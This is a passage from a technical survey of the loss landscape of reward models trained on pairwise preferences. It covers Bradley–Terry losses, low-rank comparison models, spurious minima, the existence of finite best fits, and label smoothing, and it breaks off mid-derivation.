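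The loss for comparisons has neither the local maximum at the origin nor the sphere of saddles orthogonal to w\* found in phase retrieval. Both come from the (tr M)² term in the loss for direct scores, 2‖M‖² + (tr M)², where tr M = ‖w‖² − ‖w\*‖². Since ‖w‖² is the average reward under w, this term penalises error in the average. Even a weight vector orthogonal to w\* can therefore predict direct scores better than w = 0 does, by bringing the average closer to the right value. Lengthening such a vector lowers the loss until its length reaches ‖w\*‖/√3, where the saddles lie.

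In a comparison the average cancels, so lengthening w in a wrong direction only adds error. If w is orthogonal to w\*, the gradient of the comparison loss is 16‖w‖²w, and gradient descent shrinks w towards the origin. Near the origin, only the component along w\* grows. Training on direct scores would give the same landscape, up to a factor of 2, if the model could add the best constant to its scores for each w.

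These results concern the expected loss. With finitely many pairs, it matters that A has both a positive and a negative eigenvalue, whereas the phase-retrieval matrix xxᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. McRae's proof that extra rank does no harm in phase retrieval relies on the absence of negative eigenvalues, so it does not carry over to pairs. For example, if all response vectors x have the same norm, adding c‖x‖² to the reward raises every score equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. A full-rank model can make this change, though a rank-one model cannot, and no number of comparisons would reveal it.

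### The same reward under the preference loss

Now let annotators give binary labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The expected preference loss is

L(w) = −E[σ(Δ\*) log σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ\*) log σ(−Δ)],

and its gradient is

∇L(w) = 2E[(σ(Δ) − σ(Δ\*))A]w.

The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so ±w\* are global minima. The Hessian at both points is 4E[σ′(Δ\*)Aw\*w\*ᵀA], which has only positive eigenvalues. Here σ′ is the derivative of σ.

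The origin is again a critical point, with Hessian

∇²L(0) = −2E[(σ(Δ\*) − ½)A].

The gap Δ\* depends only on the components of x and x′ along w\*. The other components are independent of Δ\*, so the Hessian entries that involve them average to zero. Along w\* the eigenvalue is −2E[(σ(Δ\*) − ½)Δ\*]/‖w\*‖². This is negative because σ(Δ\*) − ½ has the same sign as Δ\*, so the origin remains a strict saddle.

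The curvature at this saddle is bounded because stronger preferences make labels more predictable, but a label's probability cannot exceed 1. The curvature is close to −2‖w\*‖² when w\* is short, is about −0.96 when ‖w\*‖ = 1, and levels off at −4/π (about −1.27) as w\* grows. Under squared loss, the corresponding value is −16‖w\*‖², which is unbounded.

No other critical point is orthogonal to w\*. If w is orthogonal to w\* and not zero, then Δ and Δ\* are independent, and Δ has mean zero. The slope of the loss along w is therefore proportional to

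w·∇L(w) = 2E[(σ(Δ) − σ(Δ\*))Δ] = 2E[(σ(Δ) − ½)Δ] > 0.

The gradient is not zero, and a small gradient descent step moves w towards the origin, as under squared loss. On the line w = cw\*, the gap is c²Δ\*, and the slope w·∇L(w) has the sign of c² − 1 for every c ≠ 0. The only critical points on that line are 0 and ±w\*.

The calculation above does not rule out critical points at an oblique angle to w\*. The gradient contains an expectation multiplying w. Under squared loss, this expectation is a multiple of M, so the equation for the critical points is easy to solve. Under the preference loss, it is E[(σ(Δ) − σ(Δ\*))A], which has no such simple form. Excluding bad minima at oblique angles requires a bound on how much the curvature of the loss varies with the gap.

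### One-bit phase retrieval from pairs

The quadratic reward also appears in signal processing, where the labels have no randomness. In *Quantization and Greed are Good*, which first appeared in 2013, Mroueh and Rosasco (2018) reduce each pair of light intensities to one bit that records which is larger. This corresponds to an annotator who always prefers the response with the higher reward (w\*·x)². They use these bits for robustness, since any strictly increasing distortion of the intensities by the detector leaves the bits unchanged.

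Finding a vector that agrees with every bit is NP-hard in general. Mroueh and Rosasco instead require agreement on average. With yᵢ = 1 if the first intensity of pair i is larger and yᵢ = −1 otherwise, they compute the leading eigenvector of

C = (1/m) Σ yᵢ(xᵢxᵢᵀ − xᵢ′xᵢ′ᵀ),

where m is the number of pairs. (Their vectors are complex, so the transpose becomes a conjugate transpose.) If ‖w\*‖ = 1, the expectation of C is λw\*w\*ᵀ for a number λ that equals 1 without noise, and w\* is its leading eigenvector. Their theorem guarantees that the squared distance between the estimate and w\*, up to a common phase, is at most ε with high probability when m is at least a constant times d log d/(ε²λ).

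This spectral method is related to gradient descent. For real vectors, the Hessian of the preference loss at the origin, computed on the same labels, is exactly −C. While w is small, a gradient step of size η multiplies it by approximately I + ηC, and repeating this multiplication is the power method for finding the leading eigenvector. Gradient descent from a typical small start therefore leaves the saddle in the direction of the spectral estimate. The theorem suggests that about d log d pairs are enough to bring this direction close to w\*, but it does not cover the rest of gradient descent's path.

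The noiseless bits do not determine the length of w\*, and the preference loss has no finite minimiser, as happens whenever all the labels agree with a single ordering. The direction of w\* is enough to rank responses but not to give the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other.

The theorem also covers noisy bits, provided that they preserve the ranking on average, meaning that λ = E[y(|x·w\*|² − |x′·w\*|²)] is positive. Exponential noise with the same standard deviation as the intensities lowers λ from 1 to 0.75. Bradley–Terry labels are also covered, because adding independent Gumbel noise to two rewards and choosing the larger sum reproduces the logistic choice probabilities. For a unit vector w\*, this gives λ = π²/6 − 1, or about 0.64. The required number of pairs is proportional to 1/λ², not 1/λ as the theorem states, because noise shrinks the mean of C without reducing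 the random spread of its terms. Bradley–Terry labels therefore require about 2.4 times as many pairs as noiseless bits.

Mroueh and Rosasco also use their estimate as the starting point for alternating minimisation, which estimates the missing phases and the signal in turn. An earlier spectral starting point, computed from the intensities themselves, required on the order of d log³ d measurements. Using bits reduces this to the order of d log d, because bits are bounded while intensities are occasionally very large. But alternating minimisation itself requires the actual intensities, so a developer who has only preferences cannot use it.

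In *One-Bit Phase Retrieval*, Chen and Yuan (2024) later gave a guarantee for gradient descent, but with bits that compare each magnitude |x·w\*| with a fixed threshold instead of a second measurement. Such a bit resembles a thumbs-up for responses above a certain quality. The threshold fixes the scale, so both the length and direction of w\* can be recovered. After a spectral start, gradient descent on a one-sided absolute loss converges at a steady rate until its error is of order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving this error takes about twice as many bits, compared with 16 times as many under the theorem for pairs, or four times with a sharper bound on eigenvectors.

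### Low-rank rewards for users and items

In *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data*, Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser (2025) study a recommender system in which preferences differ between users, whereas a single quadratic reward gives every annotator the same preferences. Each of n₁ users has a feature vector Uᵤ and each of n₂ items a feature vector Vᵢ, both of length r. The score of item i for user u is the inner product Uᵤ·Vᵢ, so the scores form a matrix X = UVᵀ of rank at most r. User u prefers item i to item j with probability g(Xᵤᵢ − Xᵤⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model if g is the logistic function. In reward modelling, a user can stand for an annotator or a prompt, and an item for a response.

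Each comparison involves a user and a pair of items, all chosen uniformly at random. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data as a function of the features. It is convex in the score matrix X, but a convex solver must handle all n₁n₂ scores, while the features have only (n₁ + n₂)r entries. For 2,000 users, 3,000 items and rank 3, there are 6 million scores and 15,000 feature entries.

Three kinds of change to the features leave every reward gap as it was:

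- An invertible linear map applied to the user features has no effect if the inverse map, suitably transposed, acts on the item features. For example, one can double all user features and halve all item features. Sankagiri and colleagues add a penalty proportional to ‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖², which favours factors of balanced size.
- Rotating the features of both users and items leaves the balance penalty unchanged too, so the analysis measures the distance to the nearest rotation of the true features.
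- Adding the same vector v to every item's features raises all of user u's scores by Uᵤ·v, which cancels in comparisons. The algorithm removes this freedom by making the item features sum to zero.

When each user's scores sum to zero in both X and X\*, the squared error on exact score gaps, averaged over all users and pairs, is 2/(n₁(n₂ − 1)) times ‖X − X\*‖². Minimising it would therefore be fully observed matrix factorisation, which has no spurious local minima. The remaining difficulties come from the logistic loss and from seeing only a small fraction of the comparisons.

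### Convergence from a warm start

Sankagiri and colleagues prove convergence for projected gradient descent. After each gradient step, the algorithm shortens any feature vector that exceeds a fixed length and subtracts the mean item vector from all item vectors. The length limit keeps the features incoherent, so no user or item dominates.

Let n = n₁ + n₂, and let Z stack the user and item features into one n × r matrix, with true value Z\*. Let μ be the largest squared row length of Z\* divided by the mean one, σᵣ the smallest non-zero singular value of X\*, and κ the ratio of the largest to the smallest. The number τ, between 0 and 1, compares the lowest and highest curvature of the loss over a range of gaps. Their Theorem 3.1 makes three assumptions besides the random choice of comparisons:

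- the number of comparisons is at least 10⁷(μrκ/τ)² n log(8n/δ);
- the squared distance from the starting point to the nearest rotation of Z\* is at most τσᵣ/50;
- the step size is below a bound proportional to (τ/(μrκ))².

With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance to the true features then shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step.

The required number of comparisons grows like nr² log n, which is close to the nr free parameters, so each user has to compare only a small share of the items as the problem grows. But the constants are large. For 2,000 users, 3,000 items and rank 3, with μ = 1.01, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7.5 trillion comparisons even if τ has its best conceivable value of 1, while only 9 billion different combinations of a user and two items exist.

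The true τ is far below 1. For the logistic function it is 4σ′(24B), where B is the squared length of the longest feature vector and so limits the size of any score. If B = ½, every score lies between −½ and ½, yet τ is about 1/40,000. This raises the required sample by a further factor of more than a billion and shrinks the allowed distance of the starting point. The theorem establishes how the requirements scale with the size of the problem, but a developer cannot use it to work out how much data to collect.

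The theorem also requires the warm start to be close to the true features. Since ‖Z\*‖² is at least 2rσᵣ, the starting point may differ from the true features by at most √(τ/(100r)) of their overall length. For rank 3 this is below 6 per cent even if τ = 1. The theorem does not describe the landscape further away.

### Why proofs for ratings do not transfer

In matrix completion, each observation is one matrix entry and involves one user and one item. Setting the unobserved entries to zero is a projection, since doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The observations are also the edges of a graph that links users to items. Standard proofs use one of these two facts to show that a random sample represents the whole matrix.

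A comparison involves one user and two items, so the data are not edges between users and items. A comparison's measurement matrix has a 1 in item i's column and a −1 in item j's, so two different comparisons by the same user can share an item. Measuring along such matrices and adding up the results is no longer a projection.

Sankagiri and colleagues therefore rebuild the argument with the matrix Bernstein inequality, which bounds how far an average of random matrices strays from its mean. Let E be the difference between Z and the nearest rotation of Z\*. Replacing Z\* by Z changes each reward gap by the sum of a linear and a quadratic term in E. The linear term ensures that a gradient step reduces the error, but the quadratic term may counteract that reduction.

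The linear part can be written in terms of matrices that depend only on the comparisons and on Z\*, and the inequality shows that their average is close to its expected value. The quadratic part is harmless only if E is small, so the proof uses the warm start. With a squared distance of at most τσᵣ/50, the bound on the quadratic part is about a quarter of the bound on the linear part. The factor τ is needed because the loss may be flat where the linear part acts and steep where the quadratic part does.

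According to Sankagiri and colleagues, the spectral initialisation used in proofs for ratings does not work for comparisons. One substitute would borrow from one-bit phase retrieval and average the measurement matrices, each multiplied by its observed gap. The expectation of this average is 2/(n₁(n₂ − 1)) times X\*, so its leading singular vectors point to the right factors. A guarantee would also require the average's random error to be small enough that the starting point lies in the ball around the solution that the theorem requires.

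### Simulations and exact labels

Sankagiri and colleagues tested the algorithm on random rank-3 score matrices, one with 200 users and 300 items and one with 2,000 users and 3,000 items. In both, the error fell exponentially when there were enough comparisons, but levelled off above zero when there were too few. Their reference sample size was (μrκ)² n log(n/δ) multiplied by ¼ for the smaller problem and ½ for the larger one, instead of by 10⁷. This gives about 13,000 and 320,000 comparisons, or 64 and 160 per user.

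Neither the warm start nor the projection was necessary in these runs. However, the starting points were not fully random, because each was the true features plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 in each coordinate. Such a point can be far from the solution and still be correlated with it, whereas a random start in a large problem is almost orthogonal to the true features. The simulations therefore support a wider region of convergence than the theorem does, but they do not test the setting of the strict-saddle results, in which the starting point contains no information about the true features.

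The labels are a larger departure from practice. Both the theorem and the simulations assume that the data contain the exact probability p that a user prefers item i to item j, rather than the user's choice. For the logistic function, log(p/(1 − p)) equals the reward gap, so "noiseless" labels are equivalent to exact measurements of the gap. A developer could approximate these labels by repeating the same comparison many times, but estimating one probability near ½ with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 labels.

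Because the preference loss is linear in the label, replacing exact choice probabilities with random binary choices leaves the expected landscape unchanged. But on a finite sample, binary labels shift the landscape so that the gradient at the true features is no longer zero. The best fit moves away from those features, and gradient descent can at most come within some statistical error of Z\*. Sankagiri and colleagues leave both binary labels and convergence from a random start as open problems.

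Their later conference version, *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data*, still assumes a warm start and reports that the method performs better than the theory predicts, even when some assumptions do not hold. In a November 2025 talk, *Learning Human Preferences From Clicks to Conversations*, Sankagiri again stated the theorem for noiseless comparisons and a warm start. Sankagiri's example had 2,000 users, 3,000 items and rank 3, with 50 comparisons per user, or about seven per free parameter overall.

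### Other estimators for binary comparisons

Researchers used factorised models of comparisons long before they had guarantees for them. In 2009, Rendle and co-authors fitted such a model to clicks and purchases by treating each as a preference for the chosen item over the rest. Park and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, scaled up the approach by optimising one factor at a time with the other fixed, which makes each step a convex problem. The guarantees from that period apply to the convex problem in X. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2018) gives bounds for convex relaxations with binary data but leaves the factorised problem open.

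One way to study a factorised problem is to show that its solution is almost the same as that of a convex problem. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain why this fails for the preference loss. They arrange the reward gaps in a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair of items. For the approach to work, the gradient of the loss with respect to this matrix must lie almost entirely in the space spanned by the two factors wherever the factorised gradient is nearly zero. But that gradient contains σ(Δ) for every gap Δ, and applying σ to each entry of a low-rank matrix produces a matrix that spans different directions.

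Their remedy is to estimate the matrix of choice probabilities by least squares, with a nuclear-norm penalty that favours low rank. The gradient is then linear in the estimate, so the argument holds. If preferences vary smoothly with the items' features, the probability matrix is close to low rank, although its rank may be higher than that of the scores. The method then applies the inverse of σ to the estimated probabilities to obtain score gaps, and averages these to obtain scores.

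Fan and colleagues bound the error of each score, using binary labels. If the number of users is on the order of the square of the number of items, the number of comparisons needed per user grows only logarithmically with the number of items. Fitting each user separately requires at least a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items. Gradient descent appears only in the proof, where it starts at the true solution, so the result does not show that it succeeds from a starting point that a developer could choose.

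Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, also use binary Bradley–Terry labels to rank language models separately for each task, assuming that the matrix of scores has low rank. A convex fit to one third of the comparisons gives approximate task features and scores. With the task features fixed, a small logistic regression on the second third gives new features for each language model. The last third is then used to update each task's features with the new model features fixed. This procedure controls the largest error in any score, as needed to identify the top models for a task. It also allows some tasks and pairs to appear more often than others, provided the frequencies differ by at most a constant factor. On data covering thirty models and ten task categories from LM Arena, a public site where people compare language models, it identified the top models more accurately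 than separate Bradley–Terry fits when comparisons were scarce.

Both methods get their guarantees by first solving a convex problem over the full matrix, which is impractical when the rows are millions of prompts. Reward models are instead trained by gradient descent on the weights. Cui and Xu use disguised convexity to overcome one of the obstacles that Sankagiri and colleagues left for gradient descent. They prove that it converges without a regulariser for the logistic loss with binary labels, and they bound the largest error in any entry. But the starting point must still be close to the solution, and each label depends on one entry of the matrix, as when a user marks an item as liked or not.

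## How the logistic loss changes the landscape

The convergence proofs for the preference loss in the previous section assume that training starts close to the solution. Further away, spurious local minima can appear because the logistic loss flattens at large gaps. On a finite set of comparisons, the best fit may also lie at infinity.

### Two competing terms in the Hessian

Consider a loss f(U) = φ(UUᵀ), where φ is convex in the matrix M = UUᵀ. Assume that φ has its minimum at M\* = U\*U\*ᵀ and that its gradient is zero there. The expected preference loss satisfies this when M\* is the generating reward. Bi and Lavaei (2020), in *Global and Local Analyses of Nonlinear Low-Rank Matrix Recovery Problems*, write the curvature of f along a direction D as

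∇²f(U)[D, D] = 2⟨∇φ(M), DDᵀ⟩ + ∇²φ(M)[UDᵀ + DUᵀ, UDᵀ + DUᵀ],

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A move from U to U + D changes M by UDᵀ + DUᵀ and by the second-order amount DDᵀ. The first term is twice the slope of φ along DDᵀ. The second is the curvature of φ along UDᵀ + DUᵀ, which is never negative because φ is convex.

As in the proof by Ge, Jin and Zheng, the useful direction is D = U − U\*R, where R rotates U\* as close to U as possible. At a critical point ∇φ(M)U = 0, so every part of DDᵀ that contains U drops out of the first term. What remains is 2⟨∇φ(M), M\*⟩, which equals 2⟨∇φ(M), M\* − M⟩, and convexity gives

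2⟨∇φ(M), DDᵀ⟩ ≤ −2(φ(M) − φ(M\*)).

The first term is therefore negative at every non-optimal critical point. Such a point can be a local minimum only if the second term, the curvature term, is at least as large in magnitude.

Suppose the curvature of φ lies between α and β, so that the curvature ratio is β/α. The first term is then at most −2α‖M − M\*‖², and the second is at most β‖UDᵀ + DUᵀ‖². Under squared error, ∇φ(M) is the error M − M\*. The condition ∇φ(M)U = 0 then means that the error is zero on the column space of U, which keeps the second term small. If the curvature is uneven, ∇φ(M) is a reweighted error, which can be zero on that space even when M − M\* is not, and the second term grows.

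### How much unevenness the proofs allow

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Global Optimality in Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, bound this effect. For the symmetric product UUᵀ, their argument gives

‖UDᵀ + DUᵀ‖² ≤ (½ + 16.8δ²)‖M − M\*‖², with δ = (β − α)/(β + α).

At a curvature ratio of 1.5, δ is 0.2 and the bracket is 1.17. One side of the inequality is then at most 1.76α‖M − M\*‖², which is less than the 2α‖M − M\*‖² on the other side, so the point is a strict saddle. The calculation no longer shows this once the ratio reaches about 1.55.

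Their theorem concerns rectangular products UVᵀ, where U and V each have r columns, with a small penalty on ‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖². If the curvature ratio is at most 1.5, every critical point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, so there are no spurious local minima. This bound must hold at all matrices of rank up to 2r and along all directions of rank up to 4r. Li, Zhu and Tang (2016), in *The Non-convex Geometry of Low-rank Matrix Optimization*, prove the symmetric case with the same threshold.

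Both papers give an example that shows why some limit is necessary. The target is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, the model is the product of the vector (x, y) with itself, and the loss is

½(1 + a)(x² − 1)² + ½(1 + a)(y² − 1)² + (xy − 1)².

Errors on the diagonal count 1 + a times as much as errors off it, so the curvature ratio is 1 + a. The point x = −y = √(a/(a + 2)) is a strict saddle when a < 2 and a spurious local minimum when a > 2. At a = 4, for example, the point is (0.82, −0.82), with a loss of 3.33. The diagonal entries are 0.67, which is fairly close to 1, but the off-diagonal entry is −0.67 and has the wrong sign. To correct the sign, x or y has to pass through zero, which makes a heavily weighted diagonal entry zero and raises the loss to at least 3.5 on the way.

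Under the logistic loss, an error of a given size also adds more to the loss when the gap is near zero than when the gap is large.

### The ratio as a range of probabilities

The curvature of the preference loss in the gap, σ(1 − σ), is ¼ at a gap of zero and p(1 − p) where the predicted probability is p. If no prediction is more confident than p, the curvature ratio is at most

1/(4p(1 − p)).

This bound applies to the user–item model of the previous section if every comparison is equally likely, the labels are exact probabilities and each user's scores sum to zero. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a gap of log(2 + √3), or about 1.317, so predictions must stay between 0.21 and 0.79. The number 1.317 also appears in Li, Zhu and Tang's result on one-bit matrix completion, where each label depends on one matrix entry through the logistic function. When every entry is observed, they find no spurious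 local minima among the factors whose product has entries no larger than 1.3169 in absolute value.

These interpretations rely on theorems about bounded gaps, not reward models specifically. Gradient descent does not guarantee that the gaps stay below the bound, and beyond it the ratio grows without limit. A developer could project the weights back into the permitted region after each step, but training might then stop at the region's boundary, a case the theorems do not cover.

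Zhu and colleagues assume that the convex loss has a critical point of low rank. If each entry has a single binary label Y, the loss has no critical point, because the gradient for each entry is σ(X) − Y, which is never zero. Their theorem therefore describes the expected loss, not the loss on one set of binary labels. The expected loss for the quadratic reward might still have bad minima at oblique angles to w\*. For that loss, the condition would apply to the curvature averaged over pairs.

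Larger gaps still leave a region around the solution without spurious minima. Let λᵣ be the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of M\*, which here has rank r. Bi and Lavaei prove that there is no spurious local minimum with ‖UUᵀ − M\*‖ ≤ ελᵣ if

δ < √(1 − 1.457ε²),

for ε up to about 0.83. If predictions reach 99 per cent, the curvature ratio is 25.25, δ is 0.924, and ε can be almost 0.32. At 99.9 per cent it can be about 0.10. The guaranteed region thus shrinks gradually as confidence grows, though the theorem does not ensure that gradient descent stays inside it.

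A developer also has to find a starting point in such a region. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2016), in *A Unified Computational and Statistical Framework for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*, find one for general low-rank losses by taking gradient steps on the full matrix and truncating it to rank r after each step. Gradient descent on the factors then converges at a steady rate, up to a statistical error. One of their examples is one-bit matrix completion. Like the convex fits in the previous section, this initialisation requires working with the full matrix.

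### Buying tolerance with extra rank

Extra columns in U can remove spurious minima. Suppose the columns of U are linearly dependent, so that Ue = 0 for some unit vector e. For any vector v, the direction D = veᵀ satisfies UDᵀ = 0, so the curvature term vanishes and the Hessian along D is 2vᵀ∇φ(M)v. At a local minimum this must be non-negative for every v. Together with ∇φ(M)U = 0 and the convexity of φ, this condition implies that the point is a global minimum. U must therefore have rank r at any spurious local minimum, and as r grows, such a minimum requires the curvature of φ to be increasingly uneven.

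Zhang (2022), in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*, makes this precise for φ(UUᵀ). If M\* has rank r\*, there are no spurious local minima when

r > ¼(β/α − 1)²r\*.

The proof minimises the curvature ratio over all convex functions that could turn a given wrong point into a spurious minimum, and shows that this ratio is at least 1 + 2√(r/r\*). Without extra rank (r = r\*), the bound is 3. Counterexamples exist from 3 upwards, so the limit of 1.5 in earlier proofs was stricter than necessary. In one simulation, Zhang started accelerated gradient descent close to a spurious point. It failed in about 95 of 100 runs with r = 3 and in none with r = 4.

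For the logistic loss with every entry or pair weighted equally, the theorem translates as follows.

| Most confident prediction | Largest gap | Curvature ratio | Rank that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.32 | 1.5 | r\* |
| 91% | 2.29 | 3 | just above r\* |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.26 | above 4.5r\* |
| 99% | 4.60 | 25.25 | above 147r\* |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 250.25 | above 15,500r\* |

The benefit holds for moderately confident predictions. At 99 per cent confidence, however, a target of rank 7 would need a factor of rank above 1,000. If the matrix has only 1,000 rows, such a factor is no smaller than a full-rank one, which has no spurious local minima for any convex φ.

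The theorem also requires the curvature bounds to hold at every symmetric matrix, and the logistic loss violates this because its curvature approaches zero. Zhang suggests adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖M‖² in such cases. If the loss is a sum of logistic losses over all entries, its curvature then lies between μ and ¼ + μ, so the ratio of the bounds is at most 1 + 1/(4μ), however large the entries are. But a ratio of 3 requires μ = 1/8, and a penalty that strong shrinks an entry with a true value of 2.29 to about 1.17 when the entry is fitted separately. Because the shrinkage is non-linear, the penalised solution may also have a higher rank than the generating reward, which raises the rank that the theorem requires.

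McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, extend the threshold 1 + 2√(r/r\*) to rectangular matrices and require the curvature ratio to stay below it only over matrices of rank up to r + r\*. Raising r relaxes the threshold, but the ratio must then hold over a larger set of matrices, so extra rank can still cause the condition to fail.

In their construction, the target has rank 1 and the loss is built to have a ratio of 8 over matrices of rank 10. Over matrices of rank 2 its ratio is only 1.95, so a search with r = 1 has a benign landscape. With r = 9 the permitted ratio rises to 7, but the actual ratio is 8, and a spurious local minimum appears. McRae and Zhang observed something similar when they fitted 50 × 51 matrices of rank 2 to 475 random Gaussian measurements each. The landscape was benign at r = 2, had spurious minima at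 slightly larger r, and became benign again as r grew further.

If every pair has equal weight, the bound 1/(4p(1 − p)) is the same at every rank, so increasing r can only improve the guarantee. With a sparse set of comparisons, the guarantee need not improve with r. A model with extra rank can also fit noise in the labels. For squared error, McRae and Zhang show that weight decay on both factors prevents this. Once the decay is as strong as the noise, their bound on the error no longer depends on r.

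### When a finite best fit exists

All of these results assume a minimum at finite scores. Whether one exists depends on which responses beat which others. In the directed win graph, an arrow runs from each response to every response it beat at least once. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit, unique up to adding the same constant to every score, exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other.

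One half of the proof assumes that the graph is not strongly connected. Some group of responses then never lost to a response outside the group. Raising all scores in the group by the same amount leaves the gaps inside it unchanged and widens every gap between a group member and an outsider it beat. If any member beat an outsider, the loss keeps falling as the shift grows, so no finite scores minimise it. If none did, the shift does not affect the loss and the fit is not unique.

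For the other half, when the scores move steadily in any direction that does not change them all equally, one group of responses rises fastest relative to the rest. Strong connection means that a response outside this group beat at least one response in it. In that comparison, the winner's score minus the loser's falls at a constant rate, so the loss eventually grows without limit. The loss therefore reaches its minimum at finite scores.

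A single response that never lost, or never won, violates the condition. Suppose that A beat B nine times out of ten and that each of them beat C once. The labels for A and B conflict, so the gap between their scores has a finite best fit of log 9, but C's score goes to minus infinity. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, compared once. If every response has its own free score, no prompt in such a dataset has a finite best fit.

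A reward model shares its weights across prompts, so a label on one prompt can limit the scores on another. For a linear reward, let dᵢ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features in the i-th comparison. The logistic loss has a finite minimiser unless some weight vector ω makes every ω·dᵢ non-negative and at least one positive. If some ω makes every ω·dᵢ positive, the data are separable.

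Separability is weak evidence that the labels are good. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear function of d features can separate 2d comparisons in general position with probability ½, even if the labels are assigned by coin flip. A scalar head on 4,096 features could therefore fit around 8,000 random labels perfectly, and training the layers below it makes a perfect fit easier.

### One pair, compared once

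Take two responses with free scores, both starting at zero, and a single label. Each step of gradient descent raises the chosen score by η(1 − σ(Δ)) and lowers the rejected score by the same amount, so the gap grows by

2η(1 − σ(Δ)) = 2η/(1 + e^Δ).

If η is small, we can treat the steps as continuous time t. The gap Δ then satisfies Δ + e^Δ = 2ηt + 1 and is close to log(2ηt) for large t. With η = 0.5, the gap is about 9.2 after 10,000 steps, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.99 per cent. Another 990,000 steps raise the gap only to 13.8.

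Suppose that, as in the two-weight example, annotators would choose the rejected response one time in four. Training passes the right gap, log 3, at the third step. The training loss keeps falling towards zero, but the expected loss on new labels for the same pair is lowest near the third step, at 0.56, and rises to 2.3 by step 10,000. The optimiser is working correctly throughout, and the expected loss rises because training fits a finite sample too closely.

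*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this drift of predicted probabilities towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. To counter it, the paper adds a penalty on the distance from a prior distribution, which guarantees a finite optimum.

### Convergence in direction

When the weights grow without limit, their direction may still converge. For a linear reward, the gradient is a sum of the vectors dᵢ, each multiplied by 1 − σ(ω·dᵢ), which is close to e^(−ω·dᵢ) once the gap ω·dᵢ is large. The comparisons with the smallest gaps soon contribute most of the gradient, so further growth widens those gaps most, relative to the length of ω. Soudry and co-authors proved in 2018 that, on separable data, gradient descent converges in direction to the vector with the largest margin, which is the unit vector whose smallest gap over the training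 comparisons is as large as possible.

This limit depends on the comparisons with the smallest margins and ignores how often each comparison occurs. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons the two responses differ only in a first feature, by 1 each time, and in one other comparison they differ only in a second feature, also by 1. All 1,001 labels favour the response with more of the feature that differs. The direction with the largest margin gives both features equal weight, although the evidence for the second is a single label that may have been chosen at random.

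Training approaches this limit extremely slowly. With a step size of 1 and both weights starting at zero, the weights are about 13.8 and 6.9 after a million steps, a ratio of two to one. Both grow logarithmically while their difference stays near log 1,000, so the second weight would take about 10³⁰ steps to reach 90 per cent of the first, and in practice the stopping time determines the reward.

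A similar result holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The product ab from the two-weight example is homogeneous, as are networks of rectified linear units without bias terms. Lyu and Li proved in 2020 that once the loss of such a network is small enough, gradient descent with very small steps approaches directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin. The loss can be this small only if the network already ranks every training pair correctly. Because the margin problem is non-convex, such a direction need not have the largest margin, or even a locally largest one. Most language models contain normalisation layers and additive connections that break homogeneity, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

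On separable data, gradient descent cannot reach the generating reward, because that reward has finite gaps. At best it recovers an ordering of the responses. This is enough if developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several responses to a prompt, but reinforcement learning with a penalty on departures from the initial policy π₀ also depends on the size of the gaps. The optimal policy there is proportional to π₀(y)e^(λr(y)), where λ sets how strongly the reward counts. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as raising λ, so developers can correct for it by adjusting λ, but that adjustment cannot correct gaps that are inflated on some prompts and accurate on others.

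### Why a second epoch can make a reward model worse

During the first epoch, or pass over the training data, each update uses a comparison that the model has not yet seen, so on average it follows the gradient of the expected loss. The minimum of that loss is at a finite point if the reward that generated the comparisons is finite. From the second epoch on, the updates follow the loss on the training sample, whose minimum may be at infinity. This fits the common practice of training for a single epoch.

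Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace the problem to rarely compared pairs. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the best fit places it infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on the fitted reward converges to the third response, whose true reward is 0.

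They prove from this that, for any sample of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the best fit's expected loss exceeds the minimum by an arbitrarily large amount with probability at least 0.09. This bound covers only cases where the single label is wrong. A correct label also produces an infinite gap, and so an infinite expected loss, which means the true probability is at least the chance that the rare pair occurs exactly once, about 0.37.

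Stopping early helps because, if all scores start equal, one gradient step on the full dataset makes the gap between two responses proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses. In the example, the first response has about 460 more wins than losses, while the third has a difference of 1 or −1, so a single unlucky label cannot put the third on top. But scoring responses this way favours those that appear often. One that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores higher than one that wins 90 of 100.

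### Iterative Data Smoothing

The remedy that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao propose changes the labels during training. The label y of each comparison starts at 0 or 1. In every epoch, the algorithm first updates the reward model on the current labels and then moves each label towards the model's own prediction:

y ← (1 − β)y + βσ(Δ).

Here β is the rate at which labels change. If a pair occurs often, its gap fits the observed frequencies before its labels have moved far. The gap for a rare pair stays near zero for longer, so its labels move towards ½ and the gradient that would widen the gap shrinks.

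For a pair with a single label, we can solve the continuous-time version exactly. If ρ is the effective step size for the gap divided by β, the gap settles where

Δ(1 + e^Δ) = ρ.

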